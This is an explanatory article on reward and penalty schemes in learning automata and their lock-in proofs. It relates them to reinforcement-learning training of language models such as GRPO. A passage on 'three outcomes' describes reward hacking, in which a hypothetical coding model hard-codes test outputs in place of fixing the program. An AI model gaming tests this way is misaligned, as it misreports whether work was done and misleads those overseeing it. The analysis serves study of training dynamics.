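# Asymmetric reward and penalty schemes and premature lock-in of learned behaviour

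## How reward and penalty change what a learner does

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error. A learner tries an action, receives a score, and becomes more or less likely to repeat it. The learner's designer decides how much successes and failures count. A success may raise the odds of repeating an action by a lot, while a failure lowers them only a little or not at all. This raises the question of when a learner that is rewarded for success but not penalised for error gets stuck on the wrong behaviour.

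How reward and penalty change what a learner does is a decades-old question for very small learners, and mathematicians have proved exact answers to it. The question became practically important again when companies began training large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, by the same kind of trial and error.

### A learner with two actions

A learner repeatedly chooses between two actions, A and B, which succeed with probabilities p_A and p_B. A is the better action, so p_A is larger than p_B, but the learner doesn't know either probability. After each choice, it finds out whether the chosen action succeeded (a reward) or failed (a penalty), but not what the other action would have done. It keeps only x, the probability that it will choose A, from one round to the next. It chooses B with probability 1 − x.

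A learning automaton keeps a probability for each action and changes those probabilities after each reward or penalty. Narendra and Thathachar (1974), in *Learning Automata A Survey*, explain the idea with a student and an erratic teacher. The student picks one of several answers and the teacher replies "right" or "wrong", but any answer can draw either reply. The student's only clue is that the correct answer draws "wrong" least often.

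Three standard update rules share the same response to success. Let α, the reward step size, be a number between 0 and 1.

- If A succeeds, x becomes x + α(1 − x).
- If B succeeds, x becomes x − αx.

Whichever action succeeds gains a fraction α of the other action's probability. An action that fails loses a fraction β of its own probability to the other action, where β is a separate penalty step size.

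- If A fails, x becomes x − βx.
- If B fails, x becomes x + β(1 − x).

The three rules differ only in the size of the penalty step β, as the formulas in *Extended Distributed Learning Automata* (Mollakhalili Meybodi and Meybodi, 2013) show. When β = 0, the rule is the reward-inaction scheme, which changes nothing after a penalty. When β = α, it is the reward-penalty scheme, which takes steps of the same size after a reward and a penalty. When β is positive but much smaller than α, it is the reward-epsilon-penalty scheme. Armstrong (2026), in *Hierarchical Learning Automata Without a Shared Reinforcement Signal*, writes this small penalty step as a fraction ε of the reward step, so that β = εα.

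In this example, x = 0.6, α = 0.1 and ε = 0.1, so the small penalty step is 0.01. Suppose the learner picks A and A fails. Reward-inaction leaves x at 0.6. Reward-penalty removes a tenth of x, giving 0.6 − 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.54. Reward-epsilon-penalty removes a hundredth, giving 0.6 − 0.01 × 0.6 = 0.594. The table gives the new value of x for every possible outcome from the same starting value.

| Outcome | Reward-inaction (β = 0) | Reward-penalty (β = 0.1) | Reward-epsilon-penalty (β = 0.01) |
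|---|---|---|---|
| A succeeds | 0.640 | 0.640 | 0.640 |
| B succeeds | 0.540 | 0.540 | 0.540 |
| A fails | 0.600 | 0.540 | 0.594 |
| B fails | 0.600 | 0.640 | 0.604 |

Under reward-penalty, a failure of A moves x to exactly the same place as a success of B. This amounts to inferring from A's failure that B would have worked. That inference is fair when one action nearly always works and the other nearly never does, but poor when both mostly fail. Suppose p_A = 0.2, p_B = 0.1 and x = 0.6. Averaged over the four outcomes, weighted by how often each occurs, reward-penalty moves x by −0.012 per round, away from the better action, because the learner tries A more often and so fails more often with A. Reward-inaction moves x by +0.0024 and reward-epsilon-penalty by about +0.001. When successes are rare, ignoring failures keeps the average movement toward the better action.

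People may also have reasons outside the mathematics for not penalising failure. *When can the two-armed bandit algorithm be trusted?* (Lamberton, Pagès and Tarrès, 2004) describes a fund managed by two traders. Each day the investors check one trader, chosen with a probability equal to that trader's share of the fund. An outstanding result transfers part of the other trader's share to the one checked. A poor result changes nothing, because the investors want to keep their traders motivated. This is the reward-inaction scheme, with x as trader A's share.

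The drawback of this scheme is that x = 0 and x = 1 are absorbing states, which the learner cannot leave once it reaches them, and a run can end at the wrong one. In simulations reported in *Improving the Speed of Response of Learning Algorithms Using Multiple Models* (Narendra, Mukhopadhyay and Wang, 2015), a typical reward-inaction run with a step size of α = 0.015 took about 500 rounds to converge with two actions and about 2,000 with ten. A larger step size speeds up convergence but makes the learner more likely to converge on the wrong action.

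These rules came from mathematical psychology, where Bush and Mosteller, among others, used them in the 1950s to describe how animals and people learn. In the Soviet Union, Tsetlin proposed automata with a fixed set of internal states as models of learning. Kaelbling, Littman and Moore reproduce his two-action design in *Reinforcement Learning*. Half of the states select one action, half select the other, and each reward or penalty moves the automaton from state to state. Varshavskii and Vorontsova then showed that an automaton could work with fewer states if its probabilities changed instead. Norman studied reward-inaction in psychology, and Shapiro and Narendra arrived at it independently as engineers in *Use of Stochastic Automata for Parameter Self-Optimization with Multimodal Performance Criteria* (1969). Shapiro and Narendra replaced the usual penalty with inaction, credited this change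 with the scheme's good convergence, and reported the scheme as optimal. By 1974 Narendra and Thathachar had corrected that claim. A designer can bring the average result as close to the optimum as desired by choosing the step size, but the scheme does not reach the optimum with certainty. Tsypkin and Poznyak nicknamed the reward-inaction learner the "benevolent automaton".

### From two actions to a language model

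A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each position, its network scores every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. A token that scores one point above another is therefore about 2.7 times as likely. The model draws a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats until the answer is complete. In reinforcement learning, a learner's policy is the set of probabilities with which it chooses its actions. For a language model, the actions are whole answers, and the policy corresponds to the automaton's x.

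*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes the training loop for programs and proofs. The model samples several answers to a prompt, a checker scores each one, and the training algorithm adjusts the network to make successful answers more likely. In mathematics and programming, the checker can be a program that compares the result with a known solution or runs tests. Researchers call this approach reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

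Whether this loop penalises wrong answers depends on the baseline as well as the reward. The algorithm multiplies its push on each sampled answer by a weight, and the simplest weight is the reward itself. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) scores a correct answer 1 and a wrong one 0. Used directly as a weight, the 0 would mean no push at all, which is reward-inaction in spirit. *Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) scores a wrong answer −1, which looks like reward-penalty. But the usual algorithms first subtract a baseline b, a reference value for how much reward to expect, from the reward r. The difference, r − b, is called the advantage. An answer with a positive advantage becomes more probable, and one with a negative advantage becomes less probable. With scores of 0 and 1 and a baseline of 0.5, a wrong answer has an advantage of −0.5, so it is penalised even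 though the reward contains no penalty. Designers mostly justify such baselines as a way to reduce noise and stabilise training, according to *Asymmetric Advantage Modulation Calibrates Entropy Dynamics in RLVR* (2026).

Suppose a small softmax learner chooses between two answers, A and B, with x = 0.6 as before. When it samples an answer, a basic policy-gradient step raises that answer's score by the product of the step size, the advantage and one minus the answer's probability, and lowers the other score by the same amount. With a step size of 0.1 and an advantage of +1, sampling A raises x from 0.6 to about 0.619, and sampling B lowers it to about 0.571. With an advantage of −1, sampling A lowers x to about 0.581. With an advantage of 0, x does not change. The numbers differ from the automaton's, but the pattern of changes is the same, and the baseline now has the role that β had.

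Group-relative methods take the baseline from the model's own recent answers. The best known, Group Relative Policy Optimization or GRPO, samples a group of answers to one prompt and computes

advantage of answer i = (reward of answer i − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Suppose the model gives eight answers and two are correct. With scores of 1 for correct and 0 for wrong, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433, so each correct answer gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Scoring wrong answers −1 instead of 0 leaves these values unchanged, because subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation cancels the difference.

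The same arithmetic works for any success rate. If a fraction p of the group is correct, a correct answer has an advantage of √((1 − p)/p) and a wrong one has −√(p/(1 − p)). The weight on a single failure is therefore p/(1 − p) times the weight on a single success. This ratio is about 0.11 at a success rate of one in ten, much like a reward-epsilon-penalty scheme. It is 1 at one in two, as in reward-penalty, and 9 at nine in ten. GRPO therefore moves from one automaton scheme to another as the model improves, separately for each prompt. If all the answers in a group earn the same score, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing through its reward. *Exploration-Preserving Policy Optimization* (2026) adds a small constant to the denominator to keep the division defined in that case.

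GRPO also gives every token in an answer the same advantage, as the formulas in *Learning from Own Solutions* (2026) show. When an answer is correct, GRPO therefore reinforces its padding and detours along with its decisive step. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* presents evidence that only a small fraction of token positions carry the useful signal. The automaton does not have this problem because its actions have no parts.

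Other algorithms differ mainly in where the baseline comes from. Proximal Policy Optimization, or PPO, trains a second network to predict the reward, while RLOO compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the others in its group. Algorithms also commonly restrain how far the model changes. Clipping removes the incentive to move a token's probability beyond a set ratio of its old value within one update. A penalty on the KL divergence, a measure of how far two sets of probabilities differ, keeps the model close to a reference version, usually the one training started from.

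Another difference is that each automaton probability is a separate number, whereas all of a language model's answers depend on the same network weights. Making one answer more or less likely therefore also changes the probabilities of similar answers, including answers to other prompts. For this reason, a proof about x gives only hypotheses about a language model, which experiments have to test.

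### Entropy and pass@k

Researchers use Shannon entropy, among other measures, to track how far a model has narrowed. It measures the randomness of a policy and equals the negative sum of each probability times its logarithm. For the two-action learner, with logarithms to base 2, entropy is 1 bit at x = 0.5, about 0.47 at x = 0.9 and about 0.08 at x = 0.99. At x = 1 it is zero, and the learner never tries the other action. For a language model, researchers usually compute entropy over the next token and average it over positions. A rapid fall in entropy during training is called entropy collapse. Some algorithms counter it directly, such as GRPO-H, a baseline method in *Exploration-Preserving Policy Optimization*, which adds the average token entropy to the quantity that training maximises.

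Entropy shows how concentrated a model's probability is, but not whether the model lost anything useful as it became concentrated. Pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct, comes closer to measuring this. If a model solves a given problem with probability p on each independent try, its chance of at least one success in k tries is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

A model that solves each of two problems half the time has the same expected pass@1, 50%, as a model that always solves one and never solves the other. With eight tries per problem, the first model's expected score (pass@8) rises to 99.6%, while the second's stays at 50%. Because pass@1 doesn't show this difference, experimenters who suspect that training only on successes narrows language models, as some experiments have found, report pass@k at large k alongside ordinary accuracy. Pass@k is imperfect because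 it counts lucky guesses as solutions, and with enough tries these become common on problems with short answers.

### Three outcomes that share one name

Lock-in occurs when a learner settles on one behaviour and further training on the same signal does not undo it, or undoes it only very slowly. It can have quite different causes.

A learner can settle on an action that earns less. In the two-action case, it ends on B although p_A is larger than p_B. The reward signal is sound and favours A on average, but B does better early on by luck, and the learner then tries A too rarely to discover that A is better. Kaelbling and colleagues describe the same problem in a learner that always picks the action with the best estimate so far, which can leave the better action "starved of data". Lamberton and colleagues call an algorithm fallible if it converges to the worse action with positive probability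 and infallible if that probability is zero, so neither term covers other kinds of failure.

A learner can also settle on one of several actions that earn the same reward, losing the others without earning any less. Lamberton and colleagues prove that this happens under reward-inaction. When p_A equals p_B and both are above zero, the average change in x is zero in every round. Individual rounds still move x up or down, and with a fixed step size the movement dies out only at 0 or 1. The probability of ending on A equals the starting value of x, so from x = 0.6, 60% of runs end with only A and 40% with only B. Similarly, a language model may drop one of two valid proof methods without losing accuracy on its training problems. The loss matters only if a later problem can be solved by the discarded method but not by the remaining one.

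The third outcome is reward hacking, in which the learner converges on an action that earns more reward than the intended one but that the designer did not want. Suppose a coding model can either fix a program or write code that recognises the test cases and prints the expected results. If the honest fix passes the tests 60% of the time and the trick passes 95% of the time, the trick is the better action by reward, which is the algorithm's only measure. Even an algorithm that always finds the highest-earning action would therefore settle on the trick.

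Penalties for failure can make this worse, since they fall mostly on the honest fix. If the learner starts with a 10% probability of using the trick and α is 0.1, reward-inaction raises that probability by about 0.3 percentage points per round on average, and reward-penalty raises it by about 3.6. Some of that difference arises because reward-penalty pushes the learner towards the alternative after any failure, whatever the trick's merits. Still, penalties that help a learner abandon an inferior action can also speed up its adoption of an unintended one. Making the trick the worse choice would require changing the reward itself.

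These cases can look alike because in each one entropy falls, one behaviour takes over, and the rest disappear from the samples. Telling them apart requires the reward rate of a behaviour that the model no longer produces, which the training log stops recording once the behaviour disappears. An experimenter has to bring the behaviour back, for example by sampling from an earlier version of the model or by prompting for it, and then score it with the same checker. A higher score than the surviving behaviour's suggests lock-in on an inferior action, and an equal score suggests an arbitrary choice among equals. If the score is lower, the learner settled on the behaviour that earns more reward, but reward measurements cannot show whether the designer wanted that behaviour.

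## Proofs for a fixed step size

Suppose A succeeds with probability p_A = 0.8 and B with probability p_B = 0.6, and the learner starts undecided at x = 0.5. It uses reward-inaction with α = 0.1. In the first round, with probability 0.4 the learner chooses A and succeeds, and x rises to 0.55. With probability 0.3 it chooses B and succeeds, and x falls to 0.45. With the remaining probability of 0.3 the chosen action fails and x stays the same. On average x rises by 0.005.

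The same sum works for any values. The learner chooses A and succeeds with probability x·p_A, which adds α(1 − x) to x. It chooses B and succeeds with probability (1 − x)·p_B, which subtracts αx. So

expected change in x = x·p_A·α(1 − x) − (1 − x)·p_B·αx = α(p_A − p_B)x(1 − x).

This is positive whenever A is the better action and x is strictly between 0 and 1, so on average reward-inaction always moves toward the better action. The step α is constant throughout the run here; steps that shrink over time behave differently.

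### The average path

Biologists call this expression the replicator equation. It describes how a type's share of a population grows in proportion to its advantage over the population average. The learner's average success rate is x·p_A + (1 − x)·p_B. A's success rate exceeds this average by (1 − x)(p_A − p_B), and multiplying that by A's share x gives the formula above, apart from the step size. *Learning Through Reinforcement and Replicator Dynamics* (Börgers and Sarin, 1997) gives conditions under which a version of Bush and Mosteller's learning model follows the replicator equation in continuous time. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) restates the theorem for a rule that multiplies the reward step by a payoff between 0 and 1. As α goes to zero, with time counted in units of 1/α rounds, the learner's random path converges to the solution of the equation over any fixed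 finite period. Some recent models of language-model training use the same equation.

The solution is easy to write down. After n rounds,

x_n ≈ x / (x + (1 − x)e^(−α(p_A − p_B)n)).

In the example, this smooth path climbs from 0.5 to 0.99 in about 230 rounds at α = 0.1 and in about 460 at α = 0.05. It reaches A from any starting share above zero, so a learner that followed it exactly could never lock in on B.

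A real learner follows its average path only approximately, and the theorem covers only a finite stretch of time, whereas lock-in concerns the whole future of a run. Lamberton and colleagues point out that comparing the learner with its average path cannot show whether lock-in occurs, because that depends on the random variation around the path.

### Why every run settles

The random variation is large. The average squared change in x per round is

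α²x(1 − x)[p_A(1 − x) + p_B·x],

which at x = 0.5 and α = 0.1 corresponds to a typical movement of about 0.042, eight times the average gain of 0.005. Both formulas contain the factor x(1 − x), so movement and noise die out together at the two ends. This is unusual. In most algorithms of this family some noise remains at an unstable resting point and eventually knocks the algorithm off it, and the standard proofs rely on that. Here there is no noise at x = 0 to do the knocking. Lamberton and colleagues describe such a point as a "noiseless trap".

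Close to the trap, at x = 0.01, B succeeds in 59% of rounds, and each success lowers x by 0.001. A succeeds in only 0.8% of rounds, but each success raises x by 0.099. Most runs slide towards zero for many rounds, even though the average change in x is slightly positive, because that average depends on a few large jumps that many runs never make.

The proof that x must end at 0 or 1 uses the average movement. By a standard theorem, a bounded quantity whose expected next value is never below its current value settles to a limit in almost every run. If runs settled between 0 and 1, the expected increases of α(p_A − p_B)x(1 − x) per round would add up without limit. But their sum cannot exceed 1 minus the starting share, because x cannot exceed 1. So x(1 − x) must go to zero. The chance of ending on A equals the starting share plus the sum of all the expected increases, so it is always higher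 than the starting share.

If x starts between 0 and 1, it approaches one of them but never reaches it. The learner's behaviour still becomes fixed in finite time. In *On the Linear Model with Two Absorbing Barriers*, Norman (1968) proved that in almost every run the learner switches between the two actions a finite number of times and then repeats one forever. He also linked the average number of switches to the chance of ending on each action. In the example, his formula gives an average of a little over 40 switches at α = 0.1 and about 96 at α = 0.05.

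### How often it settles on the worse action

Consider a run in which the learner happens never to choose A. Each success of B multiplies x by 1 − α, so x shrinks geometrically, and so does the chance of choosing A in the next round. Added up over all future rounds, those chances come to a finite total, on average x/(p_B·α), or about 8.3 in the example. A run can dodge a finite total of chances with positive probability. (If the chances didn't shrink, their total would be infinite and the learner would be certain to try A sooner or later.) Lamberton and colleagues turn this argument into a lower bound:

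probability of locking in on B ≥ (1 − x)^(1/(p_B·α)).

The bound is above zero for every fixed step size, so reward-inaction with a fixed step is fallible. The one exception is when action B never succeeds and so is never reinforced.

The bound is a poor estimate from an even start. For the example at α = 0.1, it gives about 1 in 100,000, because it counts only the runs in which the learner never tries A. In most runs that end on B, the learner tries A many times first. The bound is much more informative near the trap, and from x = 0.01 it gives a chance of at least 85% of ending on B.

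Norman had proved much closer limits in 1968. They rely on the fact that the risk depends only on the ratio of p_A to p_B. Failures change nothing under reward-inaction, so only the sequence of successes matters. Multiplying both success rates by the same factor changes how long the learner waits between successes but not which action they tend to come from. Rates of 0.08 and 0.06 therefore carry the same risk as 0.8 and 0.6, but the run takes about ten times as long.

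Norman's theorem traps the probability of wrong lock-in between two values of the expression

(e^(k(1 − x)/α) − 1) / (e^(k/α) − 1).

The upper limit uses the positive k that solves (e^k − 1)/k = p_A/p_B, and the lower limit uses the positive k that solves (1 − e^(−k))/k = p_B/p_A. When p_A/p_B = 0.8/0.6, k is about 0.550 for the upper limit and 0.606 for the lower. The table gives the resulting limits for a learner that initially chooses A half the time and for one that initially chooses A a tenth of the time.

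| Step size α | Wrong lock-in from x = 0.5 | Wrong lock-in from x = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 18–20% | 73–74% |
| 0.1 | 4.6–6.0% | 54–58% |
| 0.05 | 0.23–0.41% | 30–33% |
| 0.01 | under 1 in 100 billion | 0.23–0.41% |

From an even start, halving the step reduces the risk sharply, roughly squaring it, while only doubling the learning time. The risks in the right-hand column are higher. At small steps the risk is close to e^(−kx/α), so it depends on the starting share relative to the step. A learner that begins with A at 0.1 needs a step five times smaller to be as safe as one that begins at 0.5. A learner can therefore easily lose an action that starts out rare, even when that action is clearly better.

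### A diffusion estimate

A single figure is sometimes more convenient than a pair of limits, and for small steps there is a simple way to get one. Let L(x) be the probability of ending on B from the current value x. One round later the learner is at a new value of x, and L(x) must equal the average of L over the possible new values. When the steps are small, L changes little between neighbouring values, so its slope L′ and curvature L″ describe it well enough, and the condition becomes

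(average change)·L′ + ½(average squared change)·L″ = 0.

This treats x as a diffusion, meaning a quantity that drifts and jitters continuously, like a speck of dust in moving air. Mosteller and Tatsuoka proposed the approximation in 1960, and Norman (1971), in *Slow Learning with Small Drift in Two-Absorbing-Barrier Models*, supplied the proof behind it. Put in the two formulas for reward-inaction and the common factor αx(1 − x) cancels, leaving

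(p_A − p_B)·L′ + (α/2)(p_A − (p_A − p_B)x)·L″ = 0.

It follows that L′ is proportional to (p_A − (p_A − p_B)x)^(2/α). Integrating, and requiring L = 1 at x = 0 and L = 0 at x = 1, gives

L(x) = [(p_A − (p_A − p_B)x)^m − p_B^m] / [p_A^m − p_B^m], with m = 1 + 2/α.

At α = 0.1, m is 21, and L(0.5) = (0.7²¹ − 0.6²¹)/(0.8²¹ − 0.6²¹), or 5.8%. At α = 0.05, L(0.5) is 0.42%. Both figures were calculated for the example and do not appear in Norman's paper.

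So the learner ends up on the worse action in about 6% of runs at the larger step and about 0.4% at the smaller one. The second figure is slightly too high, since the 1968 theorem caps it at 0.41%, and the true value could be well below that. The approximation is less accurate at the smaller step because Norman justified it for reward gaps about as small as the step, and the gap of 0.2 is four times the smaller step but only twice the larger one.

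### What "epsilon-optimal" promises

Engineers describe reward-inaction as epsilon-optimal. In the definition that Narendra and colleagues give, a scheme is epsilon-optimal if a suitable choice of its parameters brings its long-run expected reward as close to the best action's as the designer likes. Reward-inaction qualifies because the risk of wrong lock-in goes to zero as α does. Norman set out to give the first proof of this and got the exponential limits above. Lamberton and colleagues later proved it by another route, with a bound that falls only in proportion to α. In the example their bound allows up to 99% wrong lock-in at α = 0.1, so it establishes the limit without saying much about any practical step. (They also remark that specialists knew the result but had not clearly established it in full generality. Norman's theorem, which covers any two positive success rates, seems to have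 done so 36 years earlier.)

In the definition, the designer picks a tolerance and then a step size α before the run begins. Once α is fixed, the risk is also fixed, and it is above zero. Running for longer does not reduce it, because the runs that went to B stay there.

Expected reward also averages over runs with different long-run rewards. At α = 0.1 the long-run expectation is about 0.79, but roughly 94% of runs earn 0.8 and the rest earn 0.6, which is less than the 0.7 that choosing by coin toss would earn.

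The term "ε-optimality" is not used consistently. Martin and Tilak (2018), in *On ε-optimality of the pursuit learning algorithm*, found at least two definitions in use and no agreed reason for preferring one. One definition requires a fixed step size at which x eventually stays above 1 − ε with probability 1. Reward-inaction cannot satisfy this at any fixed step size, because x goes to zero in some runs. Readers therefore need to check whether the term refers to an average over runs or to what happens in each run.

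### Two equally good actions

When p_A = p_B, A's chance of winning equals its starting share because the average of x over many runs stays at its starting value. Each run ends at 0 or 1, so the final average is the fraction of runs that end at 1, which are the runs A wins. If x starts at 0.1, A wins one run in ten.

When both actions succeed equally often, only noise pushes the learner towards one of them. Lamberton and colleagues show that the average of x(1 − x), which measures how mixed the behaviour still is, shrinks by a factor of 1 − p·α² per round, where p is the common success rate. With p = 0.7, this average halves after about 99 rounds at α = 0.1 and after about 396 at α = 0.05. A smaller step therefore delays the loss of one action but does not prevent it or change the odds of which action is lost, unlike its effect when one action is better.

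Norman's version of the result is more general because it lets each action have its own step size. The product of step size and success rate then has to be equal for the two actions. In the example, suppose a success of B moved x by a fraction 0.133 while a success of A still moved it by 0.1. Both products would be 0.08, and the learner would be as likely to end on B, which fails 40% of the time, as on A, which fails 20% of the time. With a slightly larger step for B, the scheme would favour B even though it succeeds less often.

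### Penalties as large as rewards

Reward-penalty removes the traps. Write c_A = 1 − p_A and c_B = 1 − p_B for the failure rates. With β = α, x moves up by α(1 − x) after a success of A or a failure of B, and down by αx after anything else. If u is the probability of an upward move, the expected change is uα(1 − x) − (1 − u)αx, which simplifies to α(u − x). Since u = x·p_A + (1 − x)·c_B,

expected change in x = α(c_B − (c_A + c_B)x).

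This is zero at x = c_B/(c_A + c_B). In the example, c_A is 0.2 and c_B is 0.4, so the resting point is 2/3. At that value, the failures that push the learner away from A balance those that push it away from B.

The formula is linear in x, so it also holds exactly for the average over runs. At α = 0.1, the gap between that average and 2/3 shrinks by 6% per round, whatever the starting point. Oommen and Thathachar called the underlying property ergodicity of the mean and wrote that the symmetric reward-penalty scheme was the only known algorithm to have it.

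A single run never settles. Even at x = 1, A fails in a fifth of rounds, and one failure lowers x to 0.9 when α = 0.1. Once the effect of the starting point has faded, x has a standard deviation of about 0.14 around 2/3 at α = 0.1, and about 0.10 at α = 0.05. A smaller step reduces the variation but leaves the mean at 2/3, so longer runs and smaller steps do not help this learner the way they help reward-inaction.

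Psychologists knew a special case of this as probability matching. In some of their two-choice experiments, exactly one response was rewarded on each trial, and an animal that chose wrongly could correct itself and still get the reward. If the animal learns as much from the correction as from a first success, the model is reward-penalty with p_B = 1 − p_A, and the resting point is p_A. When one side is rewarded on 70% of trials, the animal comes to try it first 70% of the time, although it would make fewer errors by always trying that side first. Norman notes that when animals could not correct their choices, experiments consistently found very high proportions of choices for the better side, which was a reason to suspect that non-reward had little or no effect on the animals. Börgers and Sarin also found a probability-matching effect in their learning model when the conditions for the pure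 replicator equation fail.

### Which scheme earns more

At its resting point of 2/3, reward-penalty has an average reward of 2/3 × 0.8 + 1/3 × 0.6, or about 0.73 per round. Reward-inaction, started at x = 0.5 with α = 0.1, has a long-run average of about 0.79. Reward-inaction does better even though it can lock in on the wrong action, because this happens in only about one run in seventeen, whereas reward-penalty chooses B a third of the time in every run.

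Each scheme's average reward falls short of 0.8 by 0.2 times the share of choices that go to B, whether B takes all the choices in a few runs or some of the choices in every run. Reward-inaction therefore earns more on average as long as its risk of locking in on B is below reward-penalty's share of B choices, c_A/(c_A + c_B), which is one third here. Starting from x = 0.1 at α = 0.1, that risk is 54–58% and the ranking reverses, with reward-inaction averaging about 0.69 and reward-penalty still averaging 0.73. At α = 0.05 the two are nearly level.

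The level of success matters as well as the starting share, and penalties do the most harm where success is rare. With p_A = 0.2 and p_B = 0.1, both actions fail most of the time, and reward-penalty rests at a share of 0.9/1.7, or 0.53, for A, barely better than chance. Reward-inaction depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities, which at two to one is more favourable than in the main example. From an even start at α = 0.1, its risk of locking in to B is below 0.2%.

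A designer might care about more than the average. Someone who will run the learner only once, and for whom a permanent 0.6 would be a disaster, could reasonably prefer a dependable 0.73. Reward-penalty could also be preferable when the success rates might change. If the rates of A and B swapped after lock-in, a reward-inaction learner with x very close to 1 would most likely go on choosing A indefinitely, while reward-penalty would drift to its new resting point of 1/3.

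### Penalties smaller than rewards

Between the two schemes lies a whole range of penalty steps. For general β, the penalties add their own terms to the expected movement of reward-inaction:

expected change in x = α(p_A − p_B)x(1 − x) + β[c_B(1 − x)² − c_A·x²].

At x = 0 this equals β·c_B, which is positive, and at x = 1 it equals −β·c_A, which is negative. Provided both actions sometimes fail, any penalty at all, however small, turns the two absorbing ends into places that the learner leaves again. In between there is exactly one resting point. Lamberton and Pagès, in *A penalized bandit algorithm*, give a formula for it and show that it always lies on the better action's side of one half. (In the case β = α their printed formula has A and B the wrong way round, which contradicts that inequality.) For the example it gives these values:

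| Penalty step relative to reward step, β/α | Resting point of x | Average reward there |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.667 | 0.733 |
| 0.5 | 0.732 | 0.746 |
| 0.1 | 0.911 | 0.782 |
| 0.01 | 0.990 | 0.798 |

As the penalty shrinks, the resting point moves towards the better action. For small penalties it falls short of 1 by roughly (β/α)·c_A/(p_A − p_B), so the shortfall grows as A's failure rate rises and as p_A and p_B get closer. Lamberton and Pagès prove convergence to the resting point for reward steps that shrink over time. With a fixed step, x keeps fluctuating around the resting point, and its long-run average only approximately equals the value in the table because the expected change is no longer linear in x.

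On these figures, a penalty one hundredth the size of the reward appears to combine the strengths of both schemes, with no absorbing state and an average reward within 0.002 of the maximum, but recovery from a bad start is slow. Suppose a run with α = 0.1 and β = 0.001 has drifted close to x = 0. Failures of B raise x by about 0.0004 per round on average, successes of B lower it by 0.06x, and the two balance near x = 0.007. At that level A succeeds about once in 190 rounds. Each such success raises x only to about 0.11, and from there a run without penalties would still fall back to B roughly half the time. The learner eventually escapes, but for several hundred rounds it behaves almost exactly like one that has locked in permanently.

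## Proofs for shrinking steps and small penalties

With a fixed step, a learner that ignores failure always runs some risk of ending on the worse action. One possible remedy is to make it learn ever more slowly, so that a lucky spell for B can no longer wipe out A's share within a few hundred rounds. Let the reward step in round n be

α_n = C/(n + C),

where the designer chooses the constant C. With C = 1 the steps are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on.

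Lamberton and colleagues proved that reward-inaction with these steps is infallible exactly when C is at most 1/p_B. For the actions used so far, with p_A = 0.8 and p_B = 0.6, the threshold is about 1.67. With C = 1 the learner converges to A with probability 1 from any starting share above zero. With C = 2 it converges to B with positive probability, but the theorem does not give the value. Neither p_A nor the gap between the two actions affects the threshold. Since p_B cannot exceed 1, C = 1 is safe even if the designer does not know the success rates.

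### Where the threshold comes from

As with a fixed step, a learner that has picked only B so far is certain to return to A exactly when its chances of picking A in each later round, if it keeps picking B, add up to infinity. After n rounds of B, the chance of picking A next has fallen roughly in proportion to n^(−C·p_B). With C = 2, the chances shrink like n^(−1.2) and their sum is finite, so the learner may never return. With C = 1, they shrink like n^(−0.6) and their sum is infinite, so the learner is certain to return. The dividing line is C·p_B = 1, where the chances shrink like 1/n and their sum is still infinite, though it grows very slowly.

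*How fast is the bandit?* (Lamberton and Pagès, 2005) proves that if the steps never increase, then in almost every run that ends on B, the learner eventually stops picking A. So if a learner is certain to keep returning to A, x cannot drift to zero and the learner cannot end on B.

Shrinking the steps is not enough if they shrink too slowly or too quickly. If they shrink like 1/√n, A's share falls so fast during a run of B choices that the chances of returning to A have a finite sum, and the learner is fallible for every C. If they shrink like 1/n², the steps themselves have a finite sum, and x can settle before it reaches either end. Steps proportional to 1/n shrink at a rate between these two.

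The usual proof relies on noise to push the process off an unstable resting point. It fails here, as it does with a fixed step, because there is no noise at x = 0. There cannot be any, because x is a probability and a random movement that could go either way could take it below zero.

The replacement argument is easiest to follow when C = 1 and both actions always succeed. After n rounds, (n + 1)x equals the starting share plus the number of times the learner has picked A. Lamberton and colleagues show that the chance of x eventually going to zero is at most the sum of the squares of the remaining steps, divided by x. In this case, that is at most 1/((n + 1)x), so once the learner has picked A a hundred times, the chance is below 1%. The learner keeps picking A, so this bound falls to zero. To extend the result to the case where A is the better action, they run two learners on the same random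 numbers and show that raising p_A never lowers x.

When two actions are equally good, a learner with a fixed step always ends up dropping one of them. If the step shrinks instead and C is at most 1/p, where p is the actions' common success rate, x settles at a random value strictly between 0 and 1, so the learner keeps both.

These results assume that each action succeeds independently on each trial, with a constant probability. In *On Ergodic Two-Armed Bandits*, Tarrès and Vandekerkhove (2012) require only that each action's running success rate approaches a limit a little faster than 1/log n, so successes and failures may cluster. They also note that the first conditions for reliable convergence came thirty years after the algorithm.

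### How slow the safe learner is

Lamberton and Pagès also worked out how fast 1 − x, the share of choices that go to B, shrinks. With C = 1, it shrinks like n^(−(p_A − p_B)), or n^(−0.2) in the example, so cutting it to a tenth takes 100,000 times as many rounds. On the average path from x = 0.5, the learner needs more than ten billion rounds to reach x = 0.99.

A fixed step of 0.01 reaches the same point in about 2,300 rounds on its average path, with a risk of wrong lock-in below 1 in 100 billion. By the definitions, the fixed-step learner is fallible and the learner with C = 1 is infallible, but almost anyone would choose the fallible one for this pair of actions. The advantage of C = 1 is that its guarantee holds for every pair of success rates and every starting share, while a fixed step of 0.01 is safe only if the gap between the success rates and the starting share are both large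 enough.

A larger C speeds up learning. At C = 1.5, which is still below the threshold in the example, 1 − x shrinks like n^(−0.3) in some runs and like n^(−1.2) in others. In the fast runs the learner eventually stops picking B altogether. The same mechanism causes wrong lock-in, but here it removes the worse action. Raising C lets the learner commit early, at first only to A and then, above 1/p_B, to B as well.

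The slowness is worst when success is rare. With a fixed step, cutting both success rates to a tenth only made learning take about ten times as long. With C = 1 and success rates of 0.08 and 0.06, 1 − x shrinks like n^(−0.02), so reducing 1 − x to a tenth of its value takes 10^50 times as many rounds. A much larger C would be safe here, since 1/p_B is about 16.7, but the designer would have to know p_B to choose it. Lamberton and Pagès consider C = 1 the only reasonable choice when the success rates are unknown, but they concede that it becomes inefficient when the two rates are close, which they regard as the usual situation.

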